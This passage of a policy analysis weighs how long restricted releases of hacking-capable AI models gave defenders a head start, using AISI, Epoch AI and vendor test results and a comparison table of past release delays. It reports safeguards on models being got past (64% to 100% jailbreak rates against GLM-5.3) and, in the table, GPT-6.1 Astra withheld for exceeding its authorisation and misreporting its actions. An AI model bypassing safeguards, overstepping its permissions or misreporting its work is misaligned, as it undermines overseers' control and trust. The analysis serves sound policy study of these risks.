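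The advantage such a law gave the leaders would depend on what it restricted. According to Johnson, Amodei considered two ways for the government to control the pace. It could limit the computing power companies use for AI research, or block the training and deployment of models whose safeguards lag behind their capabilities. He preferred the second because it rewards companies for building better safeguards. A cap on computing power might help smaller developers if it applied only to the largest companies, whereas a safeguard requirement favours whoever can pay for the best safety team.

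Mowshowitz worries that such rules might achieve too little. The leading companies already test their models before release, so a legal duty to test changes nothing unless a bad result has consequences. He also doubts that anyone could write requirements for risk reports that a company such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. Amodei's proposal partly addresses the first objection, since regulators could block commercial releases, and even internal training or deployment, if they judged the risks unacceptable.

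### How rivals responded

OpenAI had matched Anthropic's promise of evaluators in September, and the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence encouraged similar steps across the industry. Altman and Brockman responded to the second essay within hours by publishing OpenAI's proposal for common standards. Both companies thus supported rules that would bind everyone, but each wanted to measure and control progress in its own way.

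Google announced Carbon within two weeks of opening Argon to paying customers, and presented that speed as an achievement. Its restrictions gave defenders early access and left time to test safeguards, but did little to delay more capable models.

Anthropic's pause in general release avoids only the risk that its unreleased models would add, because attackers can try to get past the safeguards on Carbon or Astra while the company improves its classifiers. That added risk could still be large if the unreleased models are much more capable than those on sale, but Anthropic has published too little about them for outsiders to judge.

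Amodei is counting on his "race to the top" to get the other companies to follow, and he thinks it works, though less strongly, even for a company that is not in the lead. OpenAI quickly copied the use of embedded evaluators, which supports his theory. But delaying a model may lose a company customers, while evaluators bring some inconvenience and loss of secrecy, so a rival's willingness to accept evaluators is limited evidence that it will also delay models. Congress may make the decision for the companies. Hakeem Jeffries, who leads the House Democrats, said in September that AI regulation would be a top priority for a Democratic majority, and his party won that majority in November.

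## How long a restriction lasts and what it achieves

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start. The company chose when the head start began, but how long it lasted depended on when other developers released similar models and how much control they kept over those models.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff start using an early version of Mythos Preview | 42 before |
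| 7 April | Anthropic announces the model and Project Glasswing | 0 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 to the public | 16 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public with its advanced hacking abilities blocked | 63 |
| 27 July | Moonshot AI's deadline for publishing the weights of Kimi K3 | 111 |
| 28 August | Z.ai's planned date for publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 | 143 |

The head start lasted 16 days, from the announcement of Mythos Preview until GPT-5.5, the first comparable model on the market, went on sale. In May, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview had completed earlier. Many Glasswing partners had a few more weeks because they had been using Mythos Preview before the announcement. Even Anthropic's own staff had the model for only 58 days before GPT-5.5 went on sale.

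### Rivals with safeguards and rivals without

GPT-5.5 helped attackers less than its test results suggest. In a joint test in July, UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure the most each model could do, according to their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The scores therefore describe what an attacker could do after getting past those safeguards. The public version of GPT-5.5 declined to write a working exploit in OpenAI's own demonstration. A criminal who got around the refusals would still be using an account that OpenAI could monitor and close.

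As AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out, none of this applies once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model. Publication ends the head start over everyone who can run the model, and the developer cannot restore it. A comparable model released with safeguards shortens the head start gradually, as attackers find jailbreaks or steal accounts.

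Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimated that one full-length attempt at its simulated attacks cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

Withdrawing a model with safeguards may push some of its users towards open models. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June, the restrictions gave Chinese developers an opportunity, according to the South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* (2026).

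### How far open-weight models trail

In July, AISI measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by matching each open model to an older closed model with similar results and counting the months between their releases. The first of its two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, each testing one skill, such as analysing a compiled program. Models had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

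The second kind was simulated attacks on whole networks. In one of these, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. AISI therefore put the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

These estimates are rough. AISI tested only two open models. Only 8 of the 70 short tasks were at expert level, so the tests provide less evidence about the highest abilities. AISI considered the network attacks weaker evidence because there were few of them, and because a model may get stuck through poor long-term planning rather than a lack of hacking skill. It also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, since it had not tried to get their best performance.

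On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which combines many benchmarks, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points, between January 2026 and May, when Epoch AI made the estimate. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This estimate is a weak guide to hacking ability, because a model can be good at general tasks but poor at hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a separate estimate from October of a 6 to 7 month lag in cyber ability.

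Adding each lag to 7 April gives a rough date by which an open-weight model should have matched Mythos Preview.

| Estimate | Lag | Implied date of a match |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | 4 to 5 months | 7 August to 7 September 2026 |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months | Early November 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general ability | 4 months | 7 August 2026 |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability | 6 to 7 months | 7 October to 7 November 2026 |

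These dates assume that open models would match an unusually large advance as quickly as they match ordinary progress. AISI warned that its results did not predict this. In June, Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend in exploit building. If open models stayed 4 to 7 months behind the trend rather than behind Mythos Preview, they would take 11 to 14 months to match it, reaching its level between March and June 2027.

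### Whether an open-weight model has caught up

Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to come close to the best closed models on AISI's main test, The Last Ones. It finished the test in 1 of 10 attempts in July, but on average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. It also failed to take full control of the target in any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best closed models did so in 20 on average.

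GLM-5.3 is a stronger candidate. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu AI, trained it specifically to find security flaws. On 14 August the company said it would delay publishing the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments.

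The launch scores included 84.5% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known flaws, compared with 83% for Mythos Preview in April. This comparison means little, because Epoch AI suspects the best models have essentially reached the limit of what CyberGym can measure.

ExploitBench gives better evidence. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran GLM-5.3 on it and got a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. This difference could easily be due to chance. In a separate session with human researchers, GLM-5.3 combined several previously unknown browser flaws into an attack that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious web page.

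*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), from Anthropic, concluded that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". In simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time and never worked against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in warning people about open models, and the result also supports its decision in April. CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, but that only compares it with other open models.

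Other tests suggest that GLM-5.3 was still behind Mythos Preview. The testing company Irregular gave it 13 attack scenarios, each with several dependent stages, and it completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Mythos Preview had completed 29.2% of its runs on the same benchmark. If the scenarios were the same, GLM-5.3 completed at most 23% of its runs, and only if it succeeded on every attempt at those three. Epoch AI's cyber index placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

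Memorised code also makes the scores harder to interpret. When Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code, the model used code recalled from its training in about 80% of the successful runs examined. It might do worse on private code it has never seen. Irregular had observed the same behaviour in closed models, so this does not necessarily widen the gap between them and GLM-5.3.

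This evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 roughly matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits but probably not at running a long attack by itself. The ability to build exploits was Anthropic's main reason for the restriction. If Z.ai kept to its schedule, the head start in that ability lasted 143 days, while the head start in long attacks may have continued into the autumn.

### What defenders did with the time

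The clearest record comes from Firefox. Its developer, Mozilla, fixed 423 security bugs in April after getting access to Mythos Preview, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Firefox updates go to hundreds of millions of users. Browser makers had previously tried mostly to make attacks too expensive for all but the richest attackers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

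Mythos Preview accounted for only part of the increase. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits better techniques for directing the models and filtering out their mistakes. According to Anthropic, the older Opus 4.6, which was already on public sale, found 22 Firefox vulnerabilities in February, more than Mozilla had received from all sources in any month of 2025. So Mozilla would probably have fixed many more bugs than usual in April even without early access to Mythos Preview.

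Other partners reported similar gains in less detail. Epoch AI quotes the security company Palo Alto Networks as saying that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks both found that Mythos Preview could combine minor flaws into a serious attack, which helped them decide which ones to fix first. These are the partners' own assessments, and Palo Alto Networks sells security products.

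Figures for flaws found are much more complete than figures for later steps, such as repair. Glasswing's first partners had found 10,000 serious flaws by June, but that count does not show how many were repaired. In OpenAI's project with Trail of Bits, about a quarter of the findings had an accepted patch, assuming each accepted patch fixed one finding.

By August, Google had fixed one of the Chrome flaws that OpenAI found with GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI was still working with maintainers on many of the model's other findings, including three critical flaws in a popular database and at least five in a mobile operating system. It did not say how many flaws had been fixed in total.

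### The time it takes to patch

Anthropic's 135-day limit on disclosure for a flaw reported on 7 April ended eight days before the planned release of GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. Maintainers who received a report after 15 April could still have been within the limit on that date. The head start was therefore barely long enough for the earliest reports, and too short for maintainers who used the full 135 days on later ones.

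AI has also made the time between an update's release and its installation more dangerous. Turning a patch into an attack used to take software analysis skills that few people had. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and it built working exploits for 8 of them without human help. It also built 8 complete attacks from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public. These attacks gave an ordinary user full control of the computer.

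By October an open model could do some of this too. Firefox is open source, so attackers can read a fix in the public code before Mozilla sends the update to users. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Mozilla usually keeps its detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, but the changed code is still public.

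The blogger jyn argues that finding and fixing software flaws is now easier than deploying the fixes. A browser can update itself within days, while a hospital may have to test each update before installing it on a medical device. Early access to a model does little for such a hospital unless someone also helps it install updates faster.

### Attacks and the missing comparison

No disaster followed the launch of GPT-5.5 or Fable 5. This could be because the head start worked, because the safeguards were good, or because attackers were slow to adopt the new models. Developers' reports, such as Anthropic's on the misuse of Claude, cover only the misuse that a developer detects on its own service. Nobody can monitor private copies of GLM-5.3 this way, so the best records of AI misuse will leave out the models with the weakest safeguards.

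Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that being able to run a model privately matters more than a few months' lead in capability. A moderately capable agent run privately could help criminal groups at many stages of an attack, from breaking in to spreading through a network. Most of these groups are not waiting for a model that can find an extraordinary flaw. If he is right, restricting only the most capable model protects against a few sophisticated attacks but does little about common cybercrime.

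Knowing what the restriction achieved would require comparing 2026 with a hypothetical year in which Anthropic released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Attackers might have broken into more systems that year, but defenders outside Glasswing would also have had the model. The actual record doesn't show which effect would have been larger.

The partners might have found the flaws without Mythos Preview. The security start-up AISLE claimed in June that its own system did better than Mythos in several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Comparing Glasswing's partners with other companies would not show whether the model was necessary, because Anthropic chose partners with especially important software and subsidised their searches. Anthropic could have separated the effect of the model from that of the money by giving comparable organisations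 the same budget and either Opus 4.6 or Mythos Preview. It could also have added the 150 organisations of the June expansion in random order and compared how many flaws the early and late groups repaired, although some hospitals and energy companies would have had to wait because of a random draw.

### Giving defenders access earlier

Researchers have mostly studied early access with theoretical models. Commey's condition is that protection be in place before capable adversaries find a substitute. Mozilla met this condition for the flaws it repaired in April and May, at least for users who installed the updates. Maintainers of software with flaws still awaiting repair in August did not meet it for those flaws.

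At Commey's assumed rates, about 31% of sophisticated adversaries and 24% of ordinary defenders outside the programme would have found a substitute in the 143 days before Z.ai's planned publication of GLM-5.3. Everyone else in both groups could get one on the day of publication. The rates are guesses, but the calculation illustrates how publishing a model can give a substitute to more people in both groups than would have found one themselves.

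Z.ai drew a different conclusion from the same concern for defenders. It presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos and argued that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools without depending on a few closed companies, Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters. Hugging Face, which hosts models, used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted in the same article replied that a hospital, unlike a ransomware gang, cannot change its tactics within a week.

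Z.ai gave its security partners a two-week head start, about a tenth of the time Anthropic allows for a single flaw. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the continuing registration that OpenAI and Anthropic require for their most capable hacking models.

A longer delay before publishing weights would help defenders more, but only if other open-weight developers also waited. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk do not yet cover open models. The reviews therefore leave out the releases that permanently end defenders' head start.

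### The cases compared

Durations in the table run from when a restriction began or was announced until the public got access, unless the entry gives another period. A rival's launch counts as a factor only if there is evidence besides the dates.

| Case | What the developer withheld | Ground | Duration | What ended it | Part played by rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The full model's weights | Fake news, spam and impersonation | 264 days | OpenAI published the weights | Replications reduced the marginal risk, though OpenAI said it kept to its schedule |
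| LaMDA and Bard, 2021 to 2023 | Google's chatbot | False and offensive answers | From 2021 to March 2023 | Google opened Bard to the public | Strong evidence that ChatGPT sped up the launch |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Weights, except for approved researchers | Misuse | 7 days | A leak | None |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 | The release | Possible help with biological weapons | About a week | Tests put it below the threshold | Made the delay more costly but did not prevent it |
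| gpt-oss, 2025 | Weights | More safety tests | About two and a half weeks past the planned date | OpenAI judged the risk acceptable | Chinese open models strengthened the case for release |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The whole model, except for partners | Building exploits | 63 days, until a successor went on sale | Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers | None shown |
| OpenAI's cyber models, from April 2026 | Versions that refuse fewer requests | Misuse by attackers | Continuing, with wider access over time | Not ended | Unclear; the first came a week after Mythos Preview |
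| Fable 5, from June 2026 | Advanced hacking, biology and chemistry abilities | Misuse by attackers | Continuing, with narrower blocks since August | Not ended | None shown |
| Fable 5 under export controls, June 2026 | All access | National security, after researchers got past some safeguards | 18 days | The US government lifted its order | None shown |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | The release, then advanced cyber abilities | Critical cyber capability | 27 days to the first outside release; longer for the advanced abilities | OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient | None shown |
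| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Weights | Finding and exploiting flaws | Two weeks planned | Z.ai's own schedule | Z.ai presented the model as a challenge to Mythos |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The whole model | Exceeding its authorisation and misreporting its actions | No end date given | No replacement date announced with the decision | None shown |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | The whole model, except for security partners | Misuse by attackers | About two weeks | Google finished further tests of its safeguards | A commercial motive, but no direct evidence |
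| Gemini 4 Carbon, October 2026 | The whole model, except for security partners | Misuse by attackers | 13 days | Google put it on sale | The same |
| Anthropic's new models, November 2026 | General release | Classifiers below the company's standard | No end date given | To end when the classifiers are good enough | Anthropic paused although rivals were launching |
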